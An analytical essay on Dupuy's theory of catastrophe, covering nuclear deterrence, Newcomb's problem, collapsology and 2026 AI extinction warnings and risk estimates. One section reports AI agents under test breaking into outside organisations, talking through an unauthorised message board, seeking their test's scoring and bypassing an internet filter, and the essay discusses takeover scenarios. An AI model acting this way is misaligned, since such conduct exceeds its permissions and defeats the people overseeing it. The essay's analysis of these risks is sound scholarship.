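Dupuy worked out his method most fully for nuclear deterrence, in which a state tries to prevent an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Before catastrophe became his main theme, he examined the ethics and prudence of deterrence in *La dissuasion nucléaire* (Dupuy, 1998), written for the Délégation générale pour l'armement, the defence ministry's procurement agency. He returned to the subject in 2019 with *La guerre qui ne peut pas avoir lieu*. According to the publisher's outline of the English translation, *The War That Must Not Occur*, he argues that a nuclear catastrophe is more likely today than during the Cold War, and that most people do not worry because they picture only a deliberate attack, which they think nobody would be mad enough to launch.

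### The deterrence game

A simple game shows why deterrence is puzzling. An attacker can attack or refrain. If he attacks, the defender can yield or retaliate. There are three possible outcomes, with the attacker's payoff given first:

- The attacker refrains, and nothing changes: (0, 0).
- He attacks and the defender yields, giving up some territory: (1, −1).
- He attacks and the defender retaliates, and the war escalates until both countries are destroyed: (−N, −N), where N is a very large number.

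Game theorists usually solve such games by backward induction, which means starting with the last decision and working back to the first. The defender decides last. Once attacked, he loses 1 if he yields and N if he retaliates, so he yields. The attacker can foresee this, so he attacks, since he will get 1 by attacking and 0 by refraining. Threatening retaliation beforehand makes no difference, because the attacker knows that the defender will have no reason to carry out the threat.

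An interviewee in *Schelling, la dissuasion et la chance* uses the interview itself to illustrate the problem. The interviewers would believe him if he threatened to walk out should it go badly, but not if he threatened to kill them both with a bazooka, because the punishment would be out of all proportion. Dupuy (2021), in *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, concludes that deterrence is rational only if it rests on a threat that would be utterly irrational to carry out.

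Dupuy also compares deterrence with criminal justice. Courts deter burglary partly because some people commit it anyway and others can see them punished. No potential attacker has ever seen how a nuclear power responds to a nuclear strike, and providing an example would be disastrous for both sides.

Strategists found a way round the credibility problem long before Dupuy wrote about it. The attacker does not have to be sure of retaliation. If he thinks it has a probability *q*, an attack is worth on average

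(1 − *q*) × 1 − *q* × N = 1 − *q*(N + 1).

He does better to refrain whenever *q* is greater than 1/(N + 1). If N is 1,000, a one-in-a-thousand chance of retaliation is enough, and the required chance shrinks as N grows. A frightened officer or a misread radar screen could start the escalation, so nobody has to decide calmly to commit suicide. The American economist Thomas Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". Arms Control Wonk (2017), a blog on nuclear policy, describes the possible loss of control as a feature of the strategy rather than a defect.

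Whether this still counts as game theory is debatable. Field (2014) argues in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn’t Occur* that Schelling's main insights depend on recognising the limits of game theory, which he was famous for applying. Dupuy goes further and maintains that deterrence requires each leader to be rational and crazy at once, like an actor who keeps some distance from his part. In a letter to *Inference*, a journal that had published Dupuy on the subject, a critic replies that Schelling recommended ambiguity, not irrationality. On this view, Richard Nixon's wish to seem mad to the North Vietnamese was one president's choice and not a principle of deterrence. The calculation supports the critic, because it requires only that the attacker be unsure what will happen.

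### Why perfect deterrence would defeat itself

Dupuy's own solution begins with "existential deterrence", a doctrine that some strategists and philosophers developed to do without the threat, on the grounds that the weapons deter by existing. The philosopher David Lewis, whom Dupuy quotes, held that "it is our military capacities that matter, not our intentions". Bernard Brodie, an early theorist of nuclear strategy, thought deterrence worked well partly because both sides feared it might fail in some great crisis, and in those circumstances "one does not tempt fate".

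Dupuy thinks this doctrine makes sense only in projected time, in which an event that never happens was never possible. If deterrence worked perfectly, then, nobody would have reason to fear nuclear war. In his 2005 Stanford paper, *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, Dupuy calls perfectly effective deterrence "self-obliterating". In *MAD Thinking*, a review of two of Dupuy's books, Bryar gives Dupuy's name for this difficulty, "the prudential paradox": deterrence has to work perfectly, but if it does, it fails.

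His answer is again the accident, ε. Deterrence averts the war but does not remove it from the future, where it keeps a vanishingly small weight. Leaders on both sides refrain from starting the war because they continue to see it in their future. They do not have to believe that the other side would choose to retaliate, since the danger is now a fate that both sides might stumble into.

The paradox of perfect success arises only in projected time. In ordinary time, a sign on a high-voltage line may keep everyone away forever, but the current would still shock anyone who touched the wire. What Dupuy calls the lack of a demonstration is then a practical problem of evidence, not a logical one. On Schelling's calculation, a tiny weight might also be enough, because the chance of war needed to deter an attacker falls as the war becomes more destructive. Dupuy would object that the calculation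 treats war and peace as two branches, but he has not shown that a president who reasoned his way would act differently from one who reasoned as Schelling did.

The risk of nuclear war accumulates over time if the danger must never vanish. If ε were an ordinary probability of one in a thousand each year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century would be nearly one in ten. Ward Wilson, who directed a project on rethinking nuclear weapons, made a similar objection in a letter to Inference (2018). He saw no paradox in deterrence. He wrote that it works reasonably well but has to be perfect, and that it will eventually fail because fallible people make and interpret the threats. He recalled that at the height of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Fidel Castro had urged Nikita Khrushchev to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if war seemed imminent, though Cuba was in the line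 of fire.

Dupuy replied that Wilson had mistaken him for a defender of the strategists. He sits on the board of a French group that campaigns for nuclear disarmament, and he has spent much of his political life attacking France's nuclear policy. He thinks deterrence may well be effective but is still an abomination, because projected time removes the gap between what a state could do and what it does. On the ordinary view, a government can say it intends to kill millions of people only so that it will never have to. According to Dupuy, France reasons this way when it threatens to kill up to sixty million nationals of an aggressor state. In projected time this excuse fails, because a state with the means to kill a billion people has, in a sense, already killed them.

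He distinguishes this from the view, which he associates with Illich and Ellul, that people will inevitably use any tool once it exists. His claim is about the nature of time, not how societies behave. The claim becomes awkward if every nuclear power dismantles its weapons before any war breaks out. By his own principle, the war would then have been impossible all along, and it would be hard to say whom those states had killed. He could answer that people have to judge the weapons now, while the future still contains the war. But that judgement would rest on the danger the weapons pose, which most critics of deterrence already accept without his theory of time.

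### Newcomb's problem and perfect prediction

Dupuy's account of deterrence grew out of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already put the million in the opaque box if he predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if he predicted that you would take both.

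One-boxers reason that people who take one box leave with a million and people who take both leave with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that the million is already in the opaque box or it isn't, so taking both brings an extra thousand either way. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2014) hold in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* that both are rational and that they disagree about what would have been true if they had chosen differently. Two-boxers assume the prediction would have been the same, while one-boxers assume the predictor would have foreseen the different choice. One-boxers can assume this without thinking that their choice causes the earlier prediction.

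The one-boxer reasons in projected time. In *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium* (2018), Fourny credits Dupuy with seeing in the 1990s how Newcomb's problem was linked to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people each do better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Lewis had already argued in a 1979 article that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. Dupuy's contribution was to propose a new kind of solution for games in general that assumes all the players reason as one-boxers and know this about one another.

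The result is the "perfect prediction equilibrium", defined for finite games in which players move in turn, see every earlier move and are never indifferent between two outcomes. It is the outcome that players would still bring about if they all knew from the start that it was coming. Fourny and colleagues find it with two rules:

- Discard an outcome if some player on the way to it, foreseeing it, could make a different move that would guarantee him something better. Such an outcome cannot be foreseen and still happen, just as a time traveller cannot prevent his own birth.
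- If everything that remains after one move is better for the player than everything that remains after his other moves, he makes that move.

In one of their examples, Peter decides whether to trust Mary with an exchange. If he doesn't, both get 0. If he does, Mary can either keep her side of the bargain, which gives both of them 1, or cheat, which gives her 2 and Peter −1. By backward induction, Mary would cheat to get 2 instead of 1, so Peter doesn't trust her and both get 0. Under perfect prediction, Peter would have foreseen the cheating and refused to trade, so an exchange in which Mary cheats cannot be the predicted outcome, and the first rule removes it. Peter then has to choose between 0 and 1, so he trusts Mary, and she keeps her word.

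Dupuy conjectured in 2000 that such a solution always exists and is unique, and that no other outcome is better for both players. Fourny and colleagues prove all three claims for games of the kind described. Games in which players choose simultaneously sometimes have no solution, according to *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019).

The same rules apply to the deterrence game, though it is not one of their three examples. An attacker who foresaw retaliation would refrain and get 0 instead of −N, so the first rule discards retaliation. He can then refrain for 0 or attack for 1, so he attacks and the defender yields. Perfect prediction therefore gives the same bad result as backward induction.

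The perfect prediction equilibrium can explain why people keep promises but not why a threat deters. Mary keeps her promise during the exchange, so Peter can foresee it. A successful threat is never carried out, and the equilibrium ignores whatever would happen off the path the players actually take. This may be why Dupuy also needs indeterminacy. The equilibrium always leaves a single outcome, whereas his account of deterrence requires a future that contains both the war and its avoidance. An appendix to *The War That Must Not Occur* recasts the book's argument as game theory, and the publisher describes the result as a radical reconstruction of that theory.

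### Luck or fear

The best-known evidence about deterrence is that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although the world has come close several dozen times. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, concluded that deterrence had not worked and that "we lucked out". In his 2020 article, Dupuy asks whether this conclusion was too hasty, since the repeated near misses may have protected us by preventing leaders from becoming complacent. He suggests that one should stay neither too close to catastrophe nor too far from it.

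For Dupuy, a near miss is more than a disaster that did not happen, because the image of the disaster remains. His daughter flew from Rio to Paris on an Air France flight the day before the same flight disappeared at sea, and he was still shaken when he wrote about it. Safe flights do not normally frighten anyone, and he doubts that he would have felt the same if she had flown a month or a year earlier.

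Suppose, for illustration, that there were thirty near misses, each with a 5 per cent chance of ending in war. The chance of surviving all thirty would be about 21 per cent, so the luck McNamara credited would have been considerable but not extraordinary. Dupuy would be right that near misses helped only if the fright from each one reduced later danger by more than the risk the near miss itself posed. The Cuban crisis may meet that standard, since within a year Washington and Moscow had set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests.

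Other near misses could not have frightened the public because the public didn't know about them. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, decided that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm, but the story became widely known only in the 1990s. *Striking Second First*, Dupuy's *Inference* essay on the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, describes how Ellsberg copied both the nuclear documents in his safe and the Vietnam papers in 1970, but chose to release the Vietnam papers first. Officials who knew about a secret near miss may have grown more careful, but a few frightened officials support Dupuy's idea much less than a frightened society would.

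### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR's August report found that agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unauthorised message board. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI published its own account, the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the same month. It had traced the attack to its agents only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

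The incident was not a near miss in Dupuy's strict sense, because the break-in happened and did limited harm, and nobody has shown that it nearly led to mass death or a lasting loss of control. It looks more like an ordinary burglary, which gives courts a chance to show that burglars are punished. This difference from nuclear weapons should help, since engineers can see an AI system escape control on a small scale and survive to study it. But the incident may also wrongly reassure them, because containing agents that were looking for their test score does not prove that anyone could contain agents with a larger aim.

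Whether the incident worked as a near miss also depends on how people responded. They could simply repair the test environment, or fear, in Dupuy's useful sense, could make companies more careful about things that had not yet gone wrong. The response included some of both. OpenAI tightened its internal controls and paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, which went beyond the tests that had failed. Anthropic reported in August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities.

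Anthropic had its own reason to worry. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Because these earlier break-ins had not been disclosed in the spring, they could not have made the industry cautious then, just as Petrov's false alarm could not have sobered the public in 1983.

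The fear did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got round an internet filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, by the Press Trust of India (2026). The July incident may have made people watchful enough to notice and report this smaller escape. But a few months is too short a time to tell, and the companies could also have made their changes in response to regulators, customers or the press.

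### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Dupuy did not write his account of deterrence for AI, and applying it there means changing the structure of the game. The most basic difference is that no adversary issues a threat in an AI accident. The nuclear threat lacks credibility because a person would have to choose to carry it out when it was no longer in his interest. An accident requires no such choice. A minister may doubt that an AI system could disable a power grid, but not because he expects someone to back down from a threat. Even a hostile AI system would probably gain nothing by announcing its intentions. The puzzle that backward induction creates therefore disappears, but people still do not believe in disasters they have been told about, which is the problem Dupuy began with.

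Existential deterrence applies better to AI because it does not rely on a threat. Lewis's advice to look at what weapons can do rather than what their owners intend makes good sense for AI. Nobody at OpenAI intended an attack on Hugging Face. An inspector who asked only about the test's purpose would have missed the danger, but might have seen it by asking what the agents were able to do.

The kind of danger AI poses can also change. Since Hiroshima, everyone has known what a nuclear weapon does to a city, so a leader in 1962 and a leader today can fear the same thing. AI developers release new systems every few months, and the next serious failure may have nothing to do with hacking. An image that guides behaviour well this year could direct attention to the wrong danger next year. Experts disagree about how large N is. Some expect an expensive industrial accident at worst, while others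 fear extinction.

Developers also gain by continuing. An attacker who refrains in the deterrence game misses a possible gain but keeps what he has, whereas an AI company that holds back gives up revenue and may lose its place to a competitor. Suppose releasing a system is worth 1 and a catastrophe would be a loss of 1,000. Someone who counted the whole loss would hold back once the risk reached about one in a thousand. A developer who counted only the company's own share, say a hundredth of the loss, would go ahead until the risk reached about 9 per cent. Keeping the catastrophe in view might make the developer take the risk more seriously, but it would not make him count other people's losses.

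### Deterring a race for superintelligence

Deterrence fits AI more closely when the players are states. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed this kind of deterrence with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The paper considers what would happen if one country tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The country's rivals would fear both that it would succeed and that it might lose control of the system, so they would sabotage the project, at first by spying and covert interference, then by open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. Knowing this, no country would try. The paper calls the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, and argues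 that it already roughly describes the position of the leading AI powers.

The resemblance to nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests. A defender in nuclear deterrence would rather yield than retaliate, but here the defender would probably rather retaliate, because a rival's permanent dominance could be much worse than the consequences of damaging a data centre. Suppose that a country which builds superintelligence unhindered gains 10 and its rival loses 10, but if the rival sabotages the project, the builder loses 2 and the rival loses 1. By backward induction, the rival would choose sabotage, so the builder does not build and stays at 0. The threat is therefore credible without Dupuy's theory of time. States could also see the threat carried out without being destroyed, which would give them a demonstration that nuclear deterrence lacks.

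The threat is difficult to put into practice. With the same figures, racing is the better choice unless the rival has at least an 83 per cent chance of detecting the project and stopping it in time. That is hard to achieve if a country can hide the decisive work among ordinary commercial research or copy the finished system to several places. The loss from sabotage may also be far greater than 1. A nuclear power whose data centres have been bombed might retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the payoffs would then begin to resemble those of the original game.

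A deterrent threat also needs a promise. *Schelling, la dissuasion et la chance* explains that the other side must believe both that you will strike back if it attacks and that you will leave it alone if it doesn't. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but it is much harder to tell when a national AI programme has become a bid for dominance. A government that stayed within the rules therefore could not be sure its rivals would agree that it had, and it might prefer to finish quickly or hide what it was doing.

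Sabotage between states would do little about an accident that a company had not noticed. OpenAI discovered what its own agents had done only after several days and a public statement from the victim. A foreign intelligence service could hardly have counted on finding out sooner.

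## Forecasts of certain collapse and warnings of AI extinction

In the second half of the 2010s, a French movement called collapsology won a large audience by announcing the end of industrial civilisation. Dupuy agreed with the collapsologists that the danger was real but thought the way they announced it made it worse. His criticism also helps sort the warnings about human extinction that AI researchers issued in 2025 and 2026, though he did not write it with them in mind.

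### Collapse "around 2030"

Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens gave the movement its name in *Comment tout peut s'effondrer* ("how everything can collapse"), published in 2015. They argued that energy, climate, finance and supply chains depend on one another so closely that a failure in one could bring down the rest. They took their definition of collapse from Yves Cochet, a former environment minister, who defined it as a situation in which most people can no longer get water, food, housing and energy through services regulated by law. Such a collapse would kill many people but leave many survivors.

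Cochet went further in *Devant l'effondrement* (2019). Dupuy quotes him as writing that the collapse of globalised society is "certain" around 2030, give or take a few years, and that human beings, however powerful, can now alter its fatal course only marginally.

In his 2020 article, Dupuy grants that the collapsologists' cause is just and that nobody can rule out a collapse. He objects that they do no more than announce a fixed future. The prophet in Dupuy's own theory announces a future in which people escape the catastrophe, whereas Cochet announces the catastrophe itself and leaves his listeners almost nothing to do about it. Dupuy adds that collapsologists confuse the certain with the necessary, and that they are among those who attribute to him a formula he disowns, that we should regard the catastrophe as certain.

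Dupuy compares the collapsologists with optimists who believe that humanity always survives its crises. Both give people a reason to do nothing, which makes the catastrophe more likely. This makes the collapsologists' forecast more accurate and the optimists' less so. Jaspers, whom Dupuy quotes against both, thought that only someone who sees the danger and never forgets it can act rationally to prevent it.

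Two different announcements of the same danger can therefore both come true. Suppose a catastrophe has a 60 per cent chance of happening if nobody mentions it. If a trusted body announces a 30 per cent risk, people take precautions that bring the risk down to exactly 30 per cent. If it announces certain doom, they give up and the catastrophe happens. Either forecast would be correct, but only the first is worth making, because it lowers the risk.

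Dupuy gives no evidence that announcing certain doom makes people give up. He also complains that the collapsologists strongly influence public opinion and add to a growing panic, which fits poorly with the charge that they demobilise people, since people who panic still act, even if foolishly. Both statements Dupuy quotes to show the collapsologists' certainty come from Cochet. Servigne and Stevens claim in their title only that everything *can* collapse.

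The collapsologists' best reply is that they care more about preparing people for the collapse than preventing it. If it is coming anyway, villagers who learn to grow their own food will suffer less than those who wait for the supermarket to reopen, and they will start sooner if they stop hoping for a rescue. Servigne and Stevens took this direction in *Une autre fin du monde est possible*, their 2018 sequel with Gauthier Chapelle, which is about living through a collapse and not just surviving it. Their reply is a good answer to the charge of demobilisation if the collapse is unavoidable. If it is avoidable, people who have moved to the country to prepare may have stopped pressing for the policies that would prevent it.

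Collapsologists like to quote Jonas's plea not to mock prophets of doom, but that defence applies only to prophets who said that people could prevent the disaster. Cochet wrote that human action could make only a marginal difference, so if globalised society is still standing in 2035, he will not be able to say that his warning saved it.

The reply also works only for disasters that leave survivors, because a person can prepare for a world without supermarkets but not for human extinction. Dupuy's criticism would therefore apply more strongly to someone who announced that AI was certain to kill everyone than it does to Cochet.

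### A catastrophe in slow motion

Some catastrophes may have no date, unlike the collapse Cochet forecasts. Dupuy (2022), in *Ce ne sera pas un bang, mais un long gémissement*, suggests we should perhaps fear a long worsening of our present troubles more than a single great disaster. The title comes from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". On climate change, Dupuy thinks that cutting emissions enough would take a cultural and political revolution that is hard to foresee in the coming decades, and that engineering the climate would prolong the arrogance that caused the problem. He considers the remaining option, adaptation, the most likely outcome and the least cheerful.

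His example is Easter Island. In the familiar version, told in Jared Diamond's best-seller *Collapse*, the islanders cut down all their trees and destroyed their own society. Dupuy credits Diamond's book with starting the collapsology movement in France. But he also reports the work of two archaeologists, Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo, who blame rats that arrived in the settlers' canoes, found no predators and ate the roots of the palms. Without wood the islanders could not build canoes, so they gave up deep-sea fishing. They did not starve, because they could eat the rats, but they stopped carving their statues.

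Hunt and Lipo regard this as a successful adaptation. Dupuy sees people who survived while their society and its gods disappeared, and he asks whether we want to live like that. It is fair to put the same question to collapsologists who concentrate on preparing.

Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, used the same line of Eliot in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like* to distinguish two kinds of failure, a whimper and a bang. In the whimper, companies and governments use AI to pursue whatever they can measure, such as profits or fewer reported crimes. The results drift from what people want, and people gradually lose the ability to correct them. In the bang, AI systems that have learned to seek influence turn on their owners during a crisis.

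According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano told reporters in October 2026 that large parts of AI development would soon be "extremely hard" for humans to follow, so they would have to rely on AI to check other AI. This could happen gradually. An engineer might let one system review another's work because the review is good and he has no time to do it himself, and a few years later he might no longer be able to.

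This loss of control could be harder to notice than the decline of Easter Island. The islanders could see that the trees had gone and they were eating rats. People who hand their decisions over to AI may become richer and healthier, and many would answer Dupuy's question by saying they do want to live like that. A critic would have to persuade them that being able to change course matters even when the course is pleasant.

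Dupuy warns that a slow catastrophe can still end abruptly. He repeats Mandelbrot's story of the sailor in the fog and adds that each problem technology solves makes people more confident that someone will solve the next. He also mocks climate scientists for saying, year after year, that the world has a few years left to act. The deadline seems to move back as we approach it, and he expects us still to be saying "there is still time" when we reach it. Warnings about AI have not followed this pattern lately, as several researchers in 2026 predicted that the danger would come sooner than they had previously thought.

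### An "if" and a resignation

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, appeared in 2025. The title is a conditional forecast, like a traffic warning, though it sounds as fatalistic as anything in Cochet. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, but people can avoid this by not building it. In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mounk recalls interviewing Soares and finding him too pessimistic about what AI would do and surprisingly optimistic about the power of public policy to stop anyone from building it.

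Dupuy's criticism of the collapsologists therefore does not apply to the book's title, which is conditional. It does apply to a reader who accepts the title's forecast and adds that somebody is bound to build the machine. That reader has made extinction certain and has no more reason to act than a reader of Cochet. A campaigner who uses the title has to defend both the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone and the claim that governments could prevent it.

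Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns*. He also said that the people building AI genuinely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This warning gives a date by which the disaster could happen, but it doesn't give a probability or claim that the disaster is certain.

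It is also mainly a report of what other people believe. According to Blanc (2026), a Quebec blogger who summarised his messages, Coxon said that several industry leaders expressed fear in private and softened it in public. He thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but felt trapped in a race they believed nobody else would run more safely. His description of OpenAI fits Dupuy's diagnosis that people do not believe what they know. His description of Anthropic fits the rival explanation, that people believe in the danger but think they would lose too much by stopping.

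In his 2022 essay, Dupuy gives another possible explanation, which he borrows from the investor Peter Thiel and describes as very conjectural. Suppose an investor privately gives capitalism a 10 per cent chance of surviving, and a share will be worth $100 if it does. The share seems to be worth $10. But the investor refuses to think about the catastrophe and considers only futures in which the share is worth $100, so he pays nearly that. Thiel was trying to explain the internet and housing bubbles, and he thought a hidden fear of the apocalypse drives investors to extreme optimism.

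The investor's reasoning is sound if a catastrophe would make cash worthless too, because he then loses nothing by ignoring it when he chooses between cash and shares. But people who can affect the odds of a catastrophe would be wrong to reason in the same way. An AI company's owners might sensibly ignore extinction when they value their stock, but not when they decide whether to release a system that could cause it. Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about the AI company DeepMind, offered Mounk a simpler account. He said that AI developers, like everyone else, are both excited and scared by technology, and that people have always accepted the risk and gone ahead.

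Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's thread. According to Blanc, he confirmed that people there did believe it, and his own estimate of the risk was more than 10 per cent over the next decade. Because this is a probability, Dupuy could not accuse Hubinger of announcing certain doom, but he would object to the number.

### Christiano's numbers

Christiano's warnings attracted even more attention, partly because he helped to invent the technique of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and partly because he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees OpenAI. He joined on 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned, and has since made several estimates, not all of the same thing.

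| Date (2026) | Event | Period | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year | All things considered | 4% |
| 9 September | The same | Three years | All things considered | 15% |
| 9 November | AI takeover | Three years | None stated | "High risk" |
| 9 November | AI takeover | None given | Fastest possible development | About 50% |
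| 16 November | AI takeover | One year | None stated | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| 16 November | Superintelligence | One year | No slowdown | About one in three |

The September figures come from a footnote in Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He wrote that he was stating subjective beliefs to show roughly how big he thought the problem was, and that he had no model behind them. The 9 November figures come from the first of three public lectures in Toronto, which Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published as a transcript titled *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a single person trying to stop the American army. The last two figures come from an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh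 Patel, which the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes at length in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

Other writers soon presented Christiano's estimates as firmer than he had. Constantin (2026) quoted him correctly, but under an inaccurate headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Blanc (2026) returned to the subject in November and wrote that his one-year estimate had risen from 4 to about 10 per cent, and his three-year estimate from 15 per cent to one in two if the companies raced without restraint.

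Neither increase is established. Christiano's September figure of 4 per cent was already proportionally closer to 10 per cent than to 1, since 10 is two and a half times 4, while 4 is four times 1. The one-in-two figure had no date and applied only if companies built AI as fast as they could, so it can be consistent with the earlier 15 per cent. For example, someone who put the risk at 50 per cent at full speed and 10 per cent otherwise, and thought there was a one-in-eight chance of full speed, would put the overall risk at 15 per cent.

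Christiano does seem to have grown more worried. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he told his Toronto audience that he now saw about a two-thirds chance of sustained acceleration in AI, up from one half two months earlier, though he had little confidence in the data. He pointed to a burst of mathematical results in October and to a test of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. AI systems did about 40 per cent of these jobs acceptably by November, up from fewer than 2 per cent a year earlier.

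Dupuy's criticism of the collapsologists doesn't apply to any of these estimates. Christiano said in the lecture that the risk depended on what people did. He gave one figure for the fastest development and separately judged the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic responses from governments. He therefore distinguished the danger if nobody reacts from the danger after people have reacted, as a careful prophet should. In the interview he also made a specific request, that AI companies stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft, which he thought would take at least some months and perhaps a year.

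Christiano came close to Noah's warning when he told his listeners in the lecture that, for most of them, the most likely cause of death was an AI accident. Like Noah, he told the crowd that they were the dead, but he left them a chance of escape. His claim implies a probability, though he did not state one. Cancer causes roughly a quarter of deaths in Canada, so AI would need about a one-in-five chance of killing a typical listener to be a more likely cause of death than cancer.

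### The case for stating probabilities

Christiano accepts the premise of Dupuy's case against probabilities. He said in Toronto that there was no class of similar events to count and that any figure was someone's subjective opinion. He gives figures anyway because words like "high" and "meaningful" are vague. A minister told of a "meaningful risk" might take it to mean one in a thousand or one in three, and those risks would justify different actions.

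Numbers also let people compare a risk with a limit. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have approved the test only if the chance was below about three in a million, according to Blanc, who notes that historians dispute the story. Hubinger's 10 per cent is more than 30,000 times that limit. The comparison is imperfect, because the physicists could calculate and Hubinger had to rely on judgement, but it would be impossible if he had said only that AI could kill everyone. Dupuy himself used numbers in 2022 to show how perilous the road to a "post-human" future was. He cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 20 per cent chance of apocalypse before the end of the century and the astronomer Martin Rees's 50 per cent.

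Probability theory can even express Dupuy's complaint against the collapsologists and the optimists. Cochet, who calls collapse certain, gives it a probability of one, and the blithe optimist gives it zero. Under the standard rule for revising beliefs, no evidence can change either figure. In *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, a debate published by Shapira, the commentator Prakash Narayanan put the chance of doom at "literally zero", though he expected AI to begin improving itself within a year. He argued that someone has to pay for every data centre and that market competition will keep any one AI from taking control of the future. These are reasons to think the risk is small, but they cannot justify a probability that no evidence could change.

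Stating probabilities can also show that a disagreement matters less than it seems. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo discussed whether AI would improve itself fast enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20 per cent and Kokotajlo at more than 50. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that the world needed a workable plan in either case. If one had said that it would happen and the other that it wouldn't, they might have spent the whole conversation on that.

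Probabilities matter most for plans that have to work in more than one future. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi argues that a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence will not arrive in 2027, or if it would fail should superintelligence take longer. He worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027, when that is only a possibility. Planning for more than one date is a difficulty for Dupuy, who asks people to organise their actions around one fixed future and gives them no way to divide their efforts among several.

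His best argument on the other side is that a person who hears "10 per cent" can take comfort in the other 90 and go back to work. Noah's neighbours might have done the same if he had given them the odds. Researchers could test this psychological claim by giving some people a figure, others a description of the day after, and others both. A speaker can also use both, as Christiano did.

Errors in numbers like these also take a long time to show. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of a takeover next year at 10 per cent, another puts it at 1 per cent, and a listener trusts them equally. If the year passes without a takeover, the listener should lower his trust in the more worried forecaster only from 50 per cent to about 48.

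## Dupuy on nanotechnology, cybernetics and intelligent machines

In 2004 Dupuy had a chance to apply his ideas to an emerging technology when he worked on a study of nanotechnology for the Conseil général des Mines, a French government body. Nanotechnology involves making materials and devices at the scale of a nanometre, a billionth of a metre, where matter often behaves in unfamiliar ways. Its promoters promised a revolution and its critics feared a disaster, but neither side had much evidence. In the same period Dupuy helped devise a way to judge a technology while it is still developing. He also argued that future engineers would deliberately give up control of their creations, and cited a branch of AI as one example.

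### The 2004 report

Dupuy wrote *Les nanotechnologies* with Françoise Roure, an inspector general of posts and telecommunications. A joint section of the Conseil général des Mines and its counterpart for information technology had included the study in its work programme to prepare for an evaluation of French policy. Dupuy and Roure (2004) put worldwide public spending on nanotechnology at 3.5 billion euros in 2003, growing by 40 per cent a year, with France accounting for 180 million euros of the total.

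The section assumed that the development of nanotechnology was inevitable. Dupuy and Roure agreed, on the grounds that nothing else could get round problems such as climate change, ageing and pollution. They warned that falling behind could endanger France's sovereignty in an "exacerbated" economic war. Roure (2004) had opened an article for the *Annales des Mines* by calling nanotechnology a key to competitiveness for the next half-century. This is awkward for Dupuy, who complained that same year that every official report put the risk of missing the race first.

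The report ends with thirteen recommendations. The most urgent are a permanent coordinator across ministries and a body responsible for carrying out the policy. Others call for a European observatory of the technology's effects on society, inspections of sites that handle nanoparticles, and more resources for the national ethics committee. None of the thirteen would have stopped a line of research. In an article that February, Dupuy had called it naive to think of a moratorium, or even of early legislation. He thought any such rule would have to be worldwide, and that the forces at work would quickly defeat it. At best, he hoped people would study the technology as fast as it advanced.

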